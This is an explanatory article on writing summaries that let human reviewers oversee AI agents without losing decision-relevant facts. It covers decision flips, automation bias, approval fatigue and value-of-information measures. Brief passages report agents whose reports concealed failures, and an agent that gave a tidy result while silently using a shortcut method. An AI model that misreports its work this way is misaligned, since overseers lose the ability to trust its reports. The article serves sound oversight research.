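# Designing Summaries for Human Oversight of AI Systems Without Losing What the Decision Depends On

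## What an oversight summary is and how a true one can mislead

An oversight summary is any shortened account that a person, the reviewer, uses to decide whether to accept, stop or correct what an AI system does. It can be a page of text, a dashboard, or the two lines above an "Approve" button. Reviewers rarely have time to read the full record of what the system did, so most of what they know about it comes from the summary.

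The need is greatest with agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in steps by using tools such as a browser, files or e-mail. An agent's trace is the record of the steps it took and the reasons it gave. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide a task, exchange messages or vote on an answer, and an orchestrator (an agent or an ordinary program) assigns the work and combines the results. If the orchestrator also writes the summary, the reviewer reads one program's account of what several others passed to it.

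### Who reads these summaries, and to decide what

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. It defines effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a summary is good if the reviewer does the right thing after reading it, and accuracy is a means to that end.

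What a summary should tell a reviewer depends on when they read it. Someone approving a single step, such as a payment, reads before it happens and decides whether to allow it. Someone accepting finished work decides whether to use a report or a batch of code. Someone watching a running system repeatedly decides whether to leave it alone. An auditor reads afterwards, perhaps because a customer complained, to work out what went wrong. One system can have several kinds of reader. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a single patient, a system designer watches for declining performance across many cases, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining.

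EU law covers only part of this range. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, includes a legal talk explaining that Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act concern high-risk systems in use and a person who can stop them or override their output. According to another talk at the seminar, an effective overseer needs sufficient control, fitting intentions and "suitable epistemic access", meaning access to the relevant facts. For most reviewers, the summary provides that access.

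### A deletion request

Here is an invented case. A group of clinics asks a multi-agent system to clear old patient records out of its database. The orchestrator gives the job to three agents, whose trace runs to about 9,000 words. Only a few passages matter:

- The records agent found 41,200 patients with no online booking in seven years. It compared 200 of them, drawn at random, with the clinics' telephone bookings. Three had seen a doctor within the past year.
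- The policy agent found that the clinics may delete a record seven years after the patient's last treatment, unless a legal hold applies (an order to keep evidence for a court case). It searched the northern clinics' register of holds and found nothing. The southern register rejected its login.
- The backup agent found a full copy from last night listed on the backup dashboard, and the same file listed as empty in the storage log.
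- The records agent and the policy agent recommended deletion. The backup agent recommended waiting.

The orchestrator turns this into an approval request:

> The system found 41,200 patient records with no online booking in seven years, the period after which policy allows deletion. A search for legal holds found none. The backup dashboard lists a full copy from last night. The records agent and the policy agent recommend deletion.

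The records manager reads it in fifteen seconds and approves.

Every sentence in the summary is true, but hardly anyone who had read the passages above would have approved the deletion. It is permanent, some of these patients still come in, nobody has looked at the southern holds, and the backup that should make a mistake reversible may not exist. Waiting a morning to check would have done almost no harm. A case like this, where the summary leads to a different decision from the one the full source supports, is a decision flip. It is still a flip even if the clinics are lucky and the backup turns out to be fine.

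The summary misleads mainly through selection, because the orchestrator left out the telephone check, the failed login, the storage log and the backup agent's advice. It also misleads, more subtly, through merging. The opening sentence joins a fact about online bookings to a rule about treatment. Seven years is the right figure for both, and the reader wrongly infers that these people have had no treatment. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting fabricated model output, includes instructions for writing test texts that encourage this kind of error. For example, if a bank expanded its equities desk in London and also opened a fixed-income operation in Frankfurt, a summariser may blend the two and put equities in Frankfurt. Unlike that false statement, the clinics' merged sentence would pass a fact-check.

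Then there is wording. "A search for legal holds found none" fits a complete search and half a search equally well.

Omissions are hard to catch because missing information leaves no passage in the summary to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE*. Researchers can measure how often AI summaries lose such facts, but the effect isn't unique to AI. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) examines misleading omissions in news previews and finds that they rarely change the topic but distort its perspective or implication, mostly through missing background. An AI model assigned those causes, so the breakdown is rough. The paper also finds that restoring the missing background or condition is often enough to prevent the wrong inference.

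*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes a case similar to the clinics' in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's norm is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the permitted tolerance, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they went back through its steps, they found that it had used one fly, which happened to move at close to the average speed, as a stand-in for the whole group. It was true that the values were within tolerance, but that was no reason to trust the method.

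### Uncertainty, contradiction, disagreement and evidence gaps

The clinics' summary obscured four different things. The categories below are a working distinction, not an established taxonomy, but they are useful because each kind of loss calls for a different response.

| What went missing | Meaning | In the clinics' trace | What the reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Nobody knows the answer | How many of the 41,200 are still patients | Get a better estimate, or pick an option that is safe either way |
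| Contradiction | Two statements cannot both be true | A full backup and an empty file | Find out which source is wrong |
| Disagreement | Judges reach different conclusions | Two agents for deletion, one for waiting | Ask for the reasons |
| Evidence gap | Nobody recorded, found or checked something the reviewer needs | The southern register of holds | Go and look |

Three active patients in a sample of 200 suggest about 600 in the whole set, but a sample that small is consistent with anything from roughly 130 to 1,800. A summary can state this ordinary uncertainty as a range. Whether the manager should believe the range depends on the system's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the claims that a well-calibrated system labels 90% certain are true.

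The backup is different because one of the two records is wrong, and someone can find out which in a few minutes. A line such as "backup probably available" would hide the conflict between the records and leave the manager with a vague doubt and nothing to check.

Judges can accept the same facts and still disagree because they weigh them differently, but the disagreement here had a simpler cause. The backup agent objected because of the storage log. Even if the request had included the line "two of three agents recommend deletion", it would still have left out the important part, the reason the third agent objected.

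Evidence gaps are the easiest to lose because a summary can use the same sentence for "we looked and found nothing" and "we didn't look". Some gaps never enter the trace. The failed login was logged, but nobody tried to restore the backup, so the trace has no entry for a restore test. A summariser that only condenses the trace cannot recover that gap, so someone has to decide beforehand what the trace should contain. Gaps can also arise before the orchestrator writes anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents working under an orchestrator failed to pass on necessary information or to ask for it, and other work on agents whose reports concealed failures.

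### Why showing everything fails too

Handing over the whole trace avoids a summary's omissions but can leave people with too much to review. Passi and Singh describe a case in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five agents, which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them at an ordinary pace would take half an hour, just to check the names of two cities. Mitchell and colleagues add that the material is dense and scattered across components that can change or disappear, and that agents produce it faster than people can meaningfully review it.

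Even readers who have time miss things. In the fly laboratory, agents sometimes moved data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. This shifts every label by one video frame. The code runs without errors and the plot looks plausible, but each label may describe the wrong moment. To catch bad analyses, the lead researcher used a plot showing only the left and right leg tips, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something earlier in the process is wrong. The plot is quick to read and catches gross errors, but it may miss a one-frame shift because the legs may still alternate.

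### Automation bias and approval by habit

People also check less when a machine has already given an answer, and they tend to accept that answer even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error this causes. People act on incorrect advice (errors of commission), and they miss problems that the system did not flag (errors of omission). The records manager made an error of omission when she didn't ask about a second register, because nothing in the request indicated that there was one. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) likewise predicts, from older research on automation, that a clinician who trusts an AI system is unlikely to recover a finding it left out. The paper's own result concerns models rather than clinicians.

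The evidence on wrong advice is firmer. *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review of clinical decision support, which found that incorrect advice leads people into errors of commission. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), one clean way to measure this is to count the cases in which someone abandons a correct initial judgment after seeing a wrong output. The same paper finds the literature split on whether time pressure makes the bias worse, so giving people more time may not fix it.

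The result is overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that overreliance is typically unintentional and comes from misplaced trust or expectations. Telling reviewers to be careful therefore seems a weak remedy. In the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews, adding explanations sometimes increased overreliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone.

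Repetition makes the problem worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites evidence of the same habit from before agents. Studies from 2010 and 2012 found that few users paid attention to or understood permission screens when installing software, and that people reflexively accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. According to the paper, agents add a new problem because the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself.

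*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most prompts are probably harmless, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Anthropic also commissioned a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt showing a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. They caught 13.6% of these commands. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The size of this effect is less certain than its direction, because Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts with its own automated check, and the testers had less to lose than real users working on their own projects. Claude Code users also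 reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, which suggests that people do push back when they can read and judge what they are shown, although a plan is also more likely to need changing.

Reports from the field point the same way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports count under both.)

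*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news summary of the company's research, adds that they step in when something seems unusual. So people may direct their attention differently as they gain experience. But users can only interrupt over something they can see, and long uneventful stretches make it harder to keep looking. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, which concludes that organisations may find it harder and costlier to motivate attentive oversight as AI systems become more reliable. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, distinguish substantive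 review, in which someone questions the evidence, from ceremonial review, in which someone only signs off. Review is more likely to become ceremonial when reviewers are overloaded or the output is fluent.

### A choice under a limit on attention

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models human attention as a budget. A reviewer who gets five requests can read each one carefully. By the three-hundredth routine request, the same reviewer is primed to keep clicking approve and lets a malicious action through. More requests can therefore make oversight worse. The paper did not observe people, but its model is consistent with the fall that Anthropic reported within sessions.

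The designer's problem is then a constrained choice. Let *R* stand for everything the reviewer would ideally know, including what nobody checked, and *B* for the attention she can spare for this decision. The task is to find a set of statements *S*, costing no more than *B* to read and understand, from which she will make the choice that *R* supports, above all where a mistake is expensive or permanent. A fact is decision-relevant if it can change which option she should choose, and decision theory offers a way to put a number on what such a fact is worth. Length is only part of the constraint. The clinics' request had 46 words, and so does this one:

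> Deletion is permanent, and the backup may be empty. The dashboard lists a full copy, but the storage log lists an empty file. Nobody has checked the southern legal-hold register. Perhaps 600 of these 41,200 patients are still active. Two agents recommend deletion, but the backup agent recommends waiting.

This version also has a drawback. It leaves out the seven-year rule, which the records manager knows by heart but a temporary replacement might not know.

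## Finding which facts could change the decision

Starting from the reviewer's choice and working back to the facts that could change it is more reliable than marking whatever looks important in a sample trace, because a fact's importance depends on what the reviewer can do about it. The second version of the clinics' request was better because its writer already knew where the problem was, but a designer has to decide what a summary will contain before the agents have run.

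### From the options to a threshold

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the reviewer's options. Approving and rejecting are rarely the only ones. She may be able to wait, ask for a check, or approve part of the job.
2. List the states of the world that would make one option better than another, such as "a legal hold covers some of these records".
3. Put a cost on choosing each option in each state. Rough numbers will do, and only their ratio matters.
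4. Work out the probability at which the best option changes.
5. For each fact that the system could report, ask whether learning it might move the probability across that point.

With two options and two states, step 4 is simple algebra. Let *p* be the probability that an action is harmful, *A* the loss from approving a harmful action and *H* the loss from holding a harmless one. The expected loss is *pA* from approving and (1 − *p*)*H* from holding, so holding is better when *p* is above *H*/(*A* + *H*). If *A* is 100 and *H* is 10, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9.1%, so a reviewer should hold even an action that is 90% likely to be harmless.

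If a wrongful deletion at the clinics is a thousand times as bad as a morning's delay, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. Nobody knows the chance that the southern register contains a relevant hold, but most people would agree that it is above 0.1%, so the request should say that the register hasn't been searched. The uncertainty about the number of active patients matters less, because the manager should wait at both the low and high ends of the range.

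Which facts could change the decision depends as much on the available options as on their consequences. If the manager could delete only the northern clinics' records, she would need to know how many of the active patients and how much of the backup problem were at those clinics. Her only options are to delete all the records or wait, so she doesn't need that breakdown.

### Three checkers and one objection

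In an invented example, three automated checkers review every action an agent proposes, and the approval request reports their vote. The costs are 100 and 10, as above. This time one checker objects.

In a quarter of past cases where only one checker objected, the objection came from the data checker, which looks for damage to stored records. The action was harmful in 30% of those cases. In the other three quarters, the objection came from the style checker, and only 2% of the actions were harmful.

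| What the reviewer reads | Probability of harm | Best choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Two of three approve" | 9% | Approve | 9 |
| "The data checker objects" | 30% | Hold | 7 |
| "The style checker objects" | 2% | Approve | 2 |

The 9% is the average over the two kinds of objection (¼ × 30% + ¾ × 2%). It is just under the threshold, so a careful reviewer who sees only the vote approves, and loses 9 per action on average. If the request names the objector, she holds the quarter of actions with the 30% risk and approves the rest. Her average loss is then ¼ × 7 + ¾ × 2 = 3.25 per action, which is 5.75 less than without the name.

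The vote count lumps together actions she should treat differently, even though the count is true and a system that printed "9% risk" beside it would be perfectly calibrated.

The same arithmetic shows when a further check is worth running. Knowing for certain whether the action is harmful would reduce the reviewer's average loss by 7 if the data checker objects and by 2 if the style checker objects. A test that always gives the right answer but adds 3 to the loss is therefore worth running after a data objection but not after a style objection.

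### Putting a value on a fact

The value of information is how much the expected result of a decision improves when the reviewer knows a fact and uses it well. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, built a set of measures on this idea. They start from an ideal reader, who knows how often each state of the world occurs and how each signal (any piece of information she might see) relates to it. She updates her beliefs correctly and picks the option with the highest expected payoff. If *V* is what she sees, *d* her choice, ω the true state and *u*(*d*, ω) the resulting payoff, she can expect

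*R*(*V*) = E[ max over *d* of E[ *u*(*d*, ω) | *V* ] ]

Here *R* is a payoff, not the body of facts it stood for earlier. The formula works from the inside out. For each possible value of *V*, it calculates the average payoff of every option and takes the highest. It then averages those highest payoffs over all possible values of *V*.

With no information, she has to choose the same option every time and gets *R*(∅). The information value of *V* is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅). In the checkers example, the payoffs are losses with a minus sign. The count is the same for every lone objection, so with only the count she gets *R*(∅), which is −9. With the name she gets −3.25, so the name's information value is 5.75, the same figure as before.

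A fact can have a high information value and still not be worth adding, because reviewers may already take it into account. Guo and colleagues therefore define a further quantity, the extra value of *V* over decisions *D* that people have already made:

*R*(*D* ∪ *V*) − *R*(*D*)

Any information people use should show in their decisions. So the ideal reader gets the decisions in place of the evidence, and the score measures how much better she does when she also gets *V*. Suppose reviewers who see only the vote already look up who objected, and hold the action whenever it was the data checker. The ideal reader can then infer the name from their decisions, so printing it adds nothing. If they approve everything, she can't infer it, and the name is worth the full 5.75. A low score can mean either that the fact is irrelevant or that people already use it.

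An organisation can use its own history to estimate how much knowing a fact would improve its decisions. It fits one statistical model that predicts outcomes from past decisions alone, and another that predicts them from the decisions and the fact. It then uses each model to choose the best option for each past case. The estimate is the difference in average outcome between the two sets of choices.

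Guo and colleagues tried the method on data from 5,524 people who judged whether videos were deepfakes, first alone and then with an AI detector's prediction. The detector's predictions held about 65% of the information value available in the task, and the unaided judgments held about 15%. After people saw the predictions, their judgments still held only about 30%, so most of the predictions' value went unused. The analysis also showed that a flickering face could add more information to people's judgments than to the detector's predictions, so a designer could draw attention to it.

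### What a summary can lose

Let *X* be the full record and *f*(*X*) the summary made from it. The loss from summarising is

*R*(*X*) − *R*(*f*(*X*))

For an ideal reader, this loss is never negative. With the record, she can write the summary herself and act on it, so she can always do at least as well as with the summary alone, and sometimes better. In the checkers example, if the record contains nothing useful beyond the objector's name, the loss is −3.25 − (−9) = 5.75.

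David Blackwell proved the general result in 1951. Source B is a garbling of source A if someone could produce B from A by a fixed rule, perhaps with random noise, without looking at the world again. Blackwell showed that this is true exactly when every ideal reader, whatever her options and however bad each mistake would be, does at least as well with A as with B. In *Multi-agent decision making*, Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) apply the theorem to groups of language models and show that a vote, a weighted average or a debate is a garbling of the information that the agents hold between them. So if an orchestrator passes on only a vote, better wording in the summary cannot recover the information that the vote left out.

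The result assumes that the summary depends only on the record. If the summarising model adds a fact from elsewhere, such as that the deletion policy expired last month, a reader could make a better decision from the summary than from the record. A fair comparison would then be between the summary and the record plus the added fact.

A summary loses nothing the decision depends on if one option is best for all the records that would be summarized the same way. A designer can therefore merge any cases that call for the same choice. Suppose a fourth checker, for privacy, were right in 40% of its lone objections. The request could describe both its objections and the data checker's as "serious", because the reviewer should hold the action either way. A colleague with a threshold of 35% would be worse off with that label, because she should approve after a data objection but hold after a privacy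 objection. A summary that is lossless for one reviewer can therefore mislead another, and two summaries that leave out different things often can't be ranked until someone specifies the decision they are for.

### Why facts cannot be scored one at a time

The value of a fact depends on what else is in the summary, so it isn't enough to score each fact separately and keep the highest-scoring ones.

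Some facts matter only together. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two signals are random bits and the true state depends on whether they match, so a reader needs both bits to learn anything about the state. The fruit-fly laboratory's one-frame shift is a practical case, since a reader can suspect it only if she knows how both programming languages count.

Thresholds produce the same effect with ordinary warning signs. Suppose 1% of actions are harmful and each of two independent signs multiplies the odds of harm by four. One sign raises the probability to 3.9%, which is below the reviewer's 9.1% threshold, so she still approves the action. Both signs raise it to 13.9%, so she should hold the action. Each sign therefore has zero value when scored separately. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical parallel in which a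 disease is so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the AI system's is enough to justify treatment, but the two combined can be. The paper also proves that the value an AI signal adds to a person's own information can be any multiple of its value alone, from zero upwards.

Other facts duplicate each other. Suppose only the data checker's objections mention a customer table. The checker's name and the mention of the table are each worth 5.75, but together they are still worth only 5.75. A designer who adds the individual scores will overstate their combined value as 11.5. If the designer instead deletes each fact while keeping the other, neither deletion does any harm, so the designer may cut both.

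The Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out credit, averages what a fact adds over every combination of the others. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024) uses it for this purpose. It would give each of the matching bits half of their joint value, and the checker's name and the table 2.875 each. This divides credit sensibly, but it doesn't tell a designer that the summary needs both bits but only one of the name and the table. To learn that, she has to compare whole summaries. Twenty facts can make more than a million summaries, so people use shortcuts, such as repeatedly adding whichever fact helps most given those already chosen. This handles duplicates well but can miss the matching bits, because neither helps when added first.

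### An experiment with highlights

Guo and colleagues also tested whether pointing people to information they had not used improves their decisions. They recruited 421 people in the United States through the online panel Prolific to guess house prices in Ames, Iowa. Participants first guessed the price of each of 12 houses from six features, then saw an AI model's prediction for each house and could revise their guesses. More accurate guesses earned a larger bonus. The researchers had relabelled two features "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that people could make little use of them.

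Some participants worked with a model that used all six features, and the others with a model that used only the four readable ones. The researchers added noise to the six-feature model's data to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But the six-feature model provided roughly twice as much information that people's own guesses lacked.

Participants also saw one of three displays. One group saw only the prediction. A second group also saw a standard explanation, a table of how far each feature had pushed the prediction up or down. A third group saw that table with highlights on the features through which the model could add the most to human guesses. The researchers chose the highlights using guesses they had collected from other people. The results below show how many percentage points lower the error was on the second guess than on the first.

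| Model | Prediction only | With explanation | With explanation and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six features | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Four readable features | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the six-feature model, the highlights improved results by about one percentage point over each of the other two displays, and both differences were statistically significant. The explanation without highlights didn't help at all. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reports a similar result using the same kind of measure. The underlying features could have improved people's decisions a good deal, but the explanations offered little on their own.

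With the four-feature model, people who saw highlights improved less than the others. Guo and colleagues report no significance test for that comparison, but the gap is about as large as the gain in the row above. Perhaps the highlights led people to double-count information they had already considered, since this model used only features they could read for themselves. The experiment did not test that explanation.

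The broader claim that a model with more to add leads to better joint decisions got weak support. Across all displays, the six-feature model beat the four-feature model by 6.24 points to 5.96, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.555), and without the highlights the four-feature model did slightly better. The researchers' reanalysis of older data from four other tasks, with 1,088 participants, gives stronger but inconclusive support. People improved most on the two tasks where the AI advice had most to add, but the order of the other two was the opposite of what the claim predicts.

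Still, the first row is the best direct evidence here for choosing what to show people based on what they have missed. The setting was favourable because the researchers created the gap in people's knowledge themselves, and they call the study a proof of concept. Guessing a price is also quite different from approving an agent's action.

### If people dispute the costs

A common objection is that people can't agree on how bad each outcome would be, such as a leaked record compared with a day's delay. Guo and colleagues note that doctors weigh a missed diagnosis differently in younger and older patients, so even one person may not have a single answer.

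The objection is less damaging than it looks, because the threshold depends only on the ratio. In the checkers example, people need to agree on how many needless holds are as bad as one harmful approval, and not on what either costs in money. They may not need to agree even on that. Keep the cost of a harmful approval at 100 and vary the cost of a needless hold:

| Cost of a needless hold | Threshold | Choice without the name | Value of the name |
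|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | Hold | 0 |
| 5 | 4.8% | Hold | 2.2 |
| 10 | 9.1% | Approve | 5.75 |
| 20 | 16.7% | Approve | 4 |
| 50 | 33.3% | Approve | 0 |

The name could change the decision whenever the threshold is between 2% and 30%, which corresponds to a holding cost between just over 2 and just under 43. Managers who disagree about that cost by a factor of ten can still agree to include the name in the summary.

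Guo and colleagues ran this kind of check on five AI models that read chest X-rays. They compared how much each model could add to radiologists' reports at thresholds from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.01. One model added more than the other four at every threshold, so a hospital could choose it without agreeing on how to weigh one kind of error against the other. If the ranking of two candidate summaries reverses at some threshold, the people responsible for the decision do need to discuss that weighting, but only to decide whether it falls above or below that point.

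### If nobody knows the probabilities

The 30% and the 2% came from past cases. A new system has none, so these rates have to be guessed, and it again helps to try several guesses. If only 15% of the data checker's lone objections were right, naming it would be worth 1.6, and if 60% were right, 5.85. The benefit varies, but the decision to name the checker is the same at both rates. It would change only if the data checker's rate fell below the threshold or the style checker's rose above it.

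Even with plenty of data, the estimates are approximate. On the X-ray task, Guo and colleagues estimated the same information value with three standard statistical methods and got 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1. They prove that the possible error shrinks as the statistical model becomes better calibrated. Approval logs also lack some outcomes, because when a reviewer holds an action, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. If reviewers usually hold actions after a data objection, the log has few outcomes for estimating that 30%. An organisation can fill part of this gap by investigating a sample of held actions.

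Rare facts that could change a decision are the hardest to find. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to extract from a text the findings that add most to an existing recommendation. On X-ray reports, adding these findings to an AI model's prediction raised the best achievable accuracy from 81.9% to 83.9%. Four of the twelve findings that helped recorded that something was absent, so absences can also be informative. But the method keeps only findings that occur often enough to estimate their value, and the paper warns that it may drop rare but important ones. A cardiologist who looked through a few cases noticed that the system had left out a patient's history of heart problems.

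In oversight, rare facts often matter most. For these facts, it is more useful to ask how likely the bad outcome would have to be to change the choice, as in the clinics' case, than to estimate how likely it is. If a one-in-a-thousand chance would be enough, a designer can keep the fact without any statistics.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) shows theoretically that a reviewer who doesn't know how good her information is can still find a strategy guaranteed to improve on her own judgment if the AI system's errors are negatively correlated with hers, meaning that it tends to err in the opposite direction. An organization would need to measure whether that holds for a particular reviewer and system.

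### If readers do better with less

The most serious objection is that extra information can make real reviewers worse off, because they get distracted, tired and confused, and they misjudge how pieces of evidence relate. An ideal reader would never be worse off, because she could ignore whatever didn't help her.

Amin and colleagues analyse one such mistake, which is treating two pieces of evidence as independent when both rest on the same source. Suppose two agents report one of the earlier warning signs, each of which multiplies the odds of harm by four, but both agents have read the same log line. The true probability of harm is 3.9%, and the reviewer should approve the action, at an expected loss of 3.9. If she counts the reports separately, she arrives at 13.9% and holds the action, at an expected loss of 9.6, so the second report leaves her worse off even though it is accurate.

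In the paper's mathematical model, the benefit of AI advice is the value of the information it adds minus a penalty for misusing the advice. When the advice overlaps little with what a person already knows, she benefits from it even if she double-counts the shared information. At moderate overlap, double-counting makes her decisions worse if the advice comes from a weak system. At high overlap, she never does better with the advice than the better of the two, she or the AI system, would do alone. These results are theoretical, although the paper cites experiments in which people neglect shared sources.

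*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. They also made less effort when the AI system was confident. The best policy found was to automate the cases where the system was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, with the AI prediction fully disclosed. This supports sending people fewer cases, but not hiding the prediction in the cases they do get. However, the gain from disclosing the prediction was negligible compared with letting people judge those cases unaided.

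A selection of facts can help even a reader who already has all of them. Guo and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether scientific papers had been accepted. It was right 62.7% of the time from the paper alone and 76.8% with the human reviews as well. Adding ComplLLM's list of findings from those reviews raised accuracy to 79.7%, even though the list only repeated information already in the reviews. The reader here was a model, but people faced with half an hour of agent messages probably have more to gain from a good selection.

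None of this makes the ideal reader useless as a benchmark. If *Q* is the payoff that real reviewers achieve with a summary, their shortfall from the ideal splits into two parts:

*R*(*X*) − *Q* = [*R*(*X*) − *R*(*f*(*X*))] + [*R*(*f*(*X*)) − *Q*]

The first bracket is the loss from information the summary left out, and the second is the loss from information it contained but people failed to use. Suppose the approval request names the objecting checker, but a tired reviewer holds only half of the actions the data checker objects to. Her average loss is about 6.1, when she could have achieved 3.25. The whole difference of about 2.9 is in the second bracket, so adding facts won't help her, but a clearer layout or fewer requests might. If the request gives only the vote, at least 5.75 is in the first bracket, and neither training nor layout can recover it. Cutting a fact makes sense when it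 improves people's use of the rest by more than the fact was worth. The formulas give the fact's worth, but measuring the improvement requires a test with real reviewers.

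## What automatic summaries leave out

To test whether a summary's omissions matter, researchers can give the same reader the full source and the summary on separate occasions and see whether the decision changes. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with 597 financial documents. The readers were language models, so the study measured how often AI summaries changed a model's decision, not a human reviewer's.

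### Counting decision flips

The documents came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US firms. Half were sections of quarterly filings where managers discuss results, and half were transcripts of earnings calls, where managers present results to investors. A small language model, GPT-5.4-mini, cut each document to 20 bullet points of one fact each, about 4% of the original length. Its instructions were to keep the "most material" facts.

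Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then played the investor. They read either the full document or the bullets, and estimated the probabilities that the company's shares would lose more than 5% in the next quarter (bear), gain more than 5% (bull) or do neither (neutral). The paper calls the average of three readings the model's belief, and the most probable label is its decision.

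Let *s*(*v*) be the probability of label *v* after reading the source, and *c*(*v*) the probability after reading the summary. The paper uses two measures:

- The flip rate is the share of documents for which the most probable label changes.
- The total variation distance is ½ Σ |*c*(*v*) − *s*(*v*)|, summed over the three labels. It is the amount of probability that moves from one label to another.

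Suppose a model gives 20% to bear, 45% to neutral and 35% to bull after reading a filing, and 10%, 35% and 55% after reading the summary. The distance is ½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20) = 0.20, and the decision flips from neutral to bull. If the summary had led to 35%, 45% and 20%, the distance would be 0.15 and the decision would not flip, because neutral would still have the highest probability.

Language models can also change their answers when they read the same text twice. Lee and colleagues therefore had each model reread the full documents, which flipped 7.0% of decisions on filings and 5.7% on calls. These rates are the noise floor, the share of decisions expected to flip even if a summary lost nothing. Summaries flipped 31.5% of decisions on filings and 24.9% on calls. On filings, the average distance was 0.153 for summaries and 0.050 for rereading.

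Changing the model that writes the summaries didn't solve the problem. Lee and colleagues tried four models, and each produced more than twice as many flips as rereading, though not on the same documents. Summaries of the same document by two different models led to different decisions about a quarter of the time. Some models' summaries pushed decisions about companies toward bear, while others pushed them toward bull. An organization that switches summarizing models may therefore change its reviewers' decisions without meaning to.

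Longer summaries helped only partly. Raising the limit from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 of the documents moved the readers' beliefs closer to those they formed from the source, but flips stayed well above the floor.

A designer can run the same comparison on her own summaries, but the flip rate needs careful interpretation because it gives a needless delay the same weight as a wrongful deletion. It also treats the decision from the full source as correct, which it may not be. When Lee and colleagues tried their best method in a commercial forecasting product, the product predicted share returns slightly better from the summaries than from the full documents.

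People may also react differently because they can draw on what they already know, whereas Lee and colleagues told their models to ignore any prior knowledge of the company.

### Headlines survive and qualifiers go

To see what the summaries had lost, the researchers had a model split each source into single facts and label them. A headline fact carries the main signal, such as a rise in revenue. A context fact changes how to read a headline, such as the fact that the rise came from a single large order. The remaining facts were labeled boilerplate. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of the facts in their summaries. Call transcripts are shorter, so more of their facts fit into 20 bullets, and their summaries kept most of the context.

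The researchers then added facts back to the summaries that had flipped a decision. On filings, restoring the missing context recovered the original decision in 37% of cases, while adding the same number of boilerplate or randomly chosen facts from the same filing recovered it in 16–19%. On calls, the figures were 33% for context and 19–27% for the other facts. Missing context therefore seems to explain some of the flips, but most remained after it was restored.

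This test is somewhat circular. The labelling instructions required the model to assess whether removing a fact would change how a reader interprets a headline, so it had already picked out the facts it predicted would matter. But that is encouraging for a designer, because it suggests that a model can find many of these qualifiers before anyone makes a decision.

### Two remedies

The simpler remedy is to ask for the qualifiers. Lee and colleagues rewrote the instructions so that any number had to come with the comparison that gives it meaning, such as last year's figure or the company's own forecast. Caveats had to stay if they would materially change the interpretation. The summary was still 20 bullets, about 4% of the source, but flips on filings fell from 31.5% to 21.2%. The new instructions also told the model what decision its reader would make, and the experiment doesn't separate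 the effects of the two changes.

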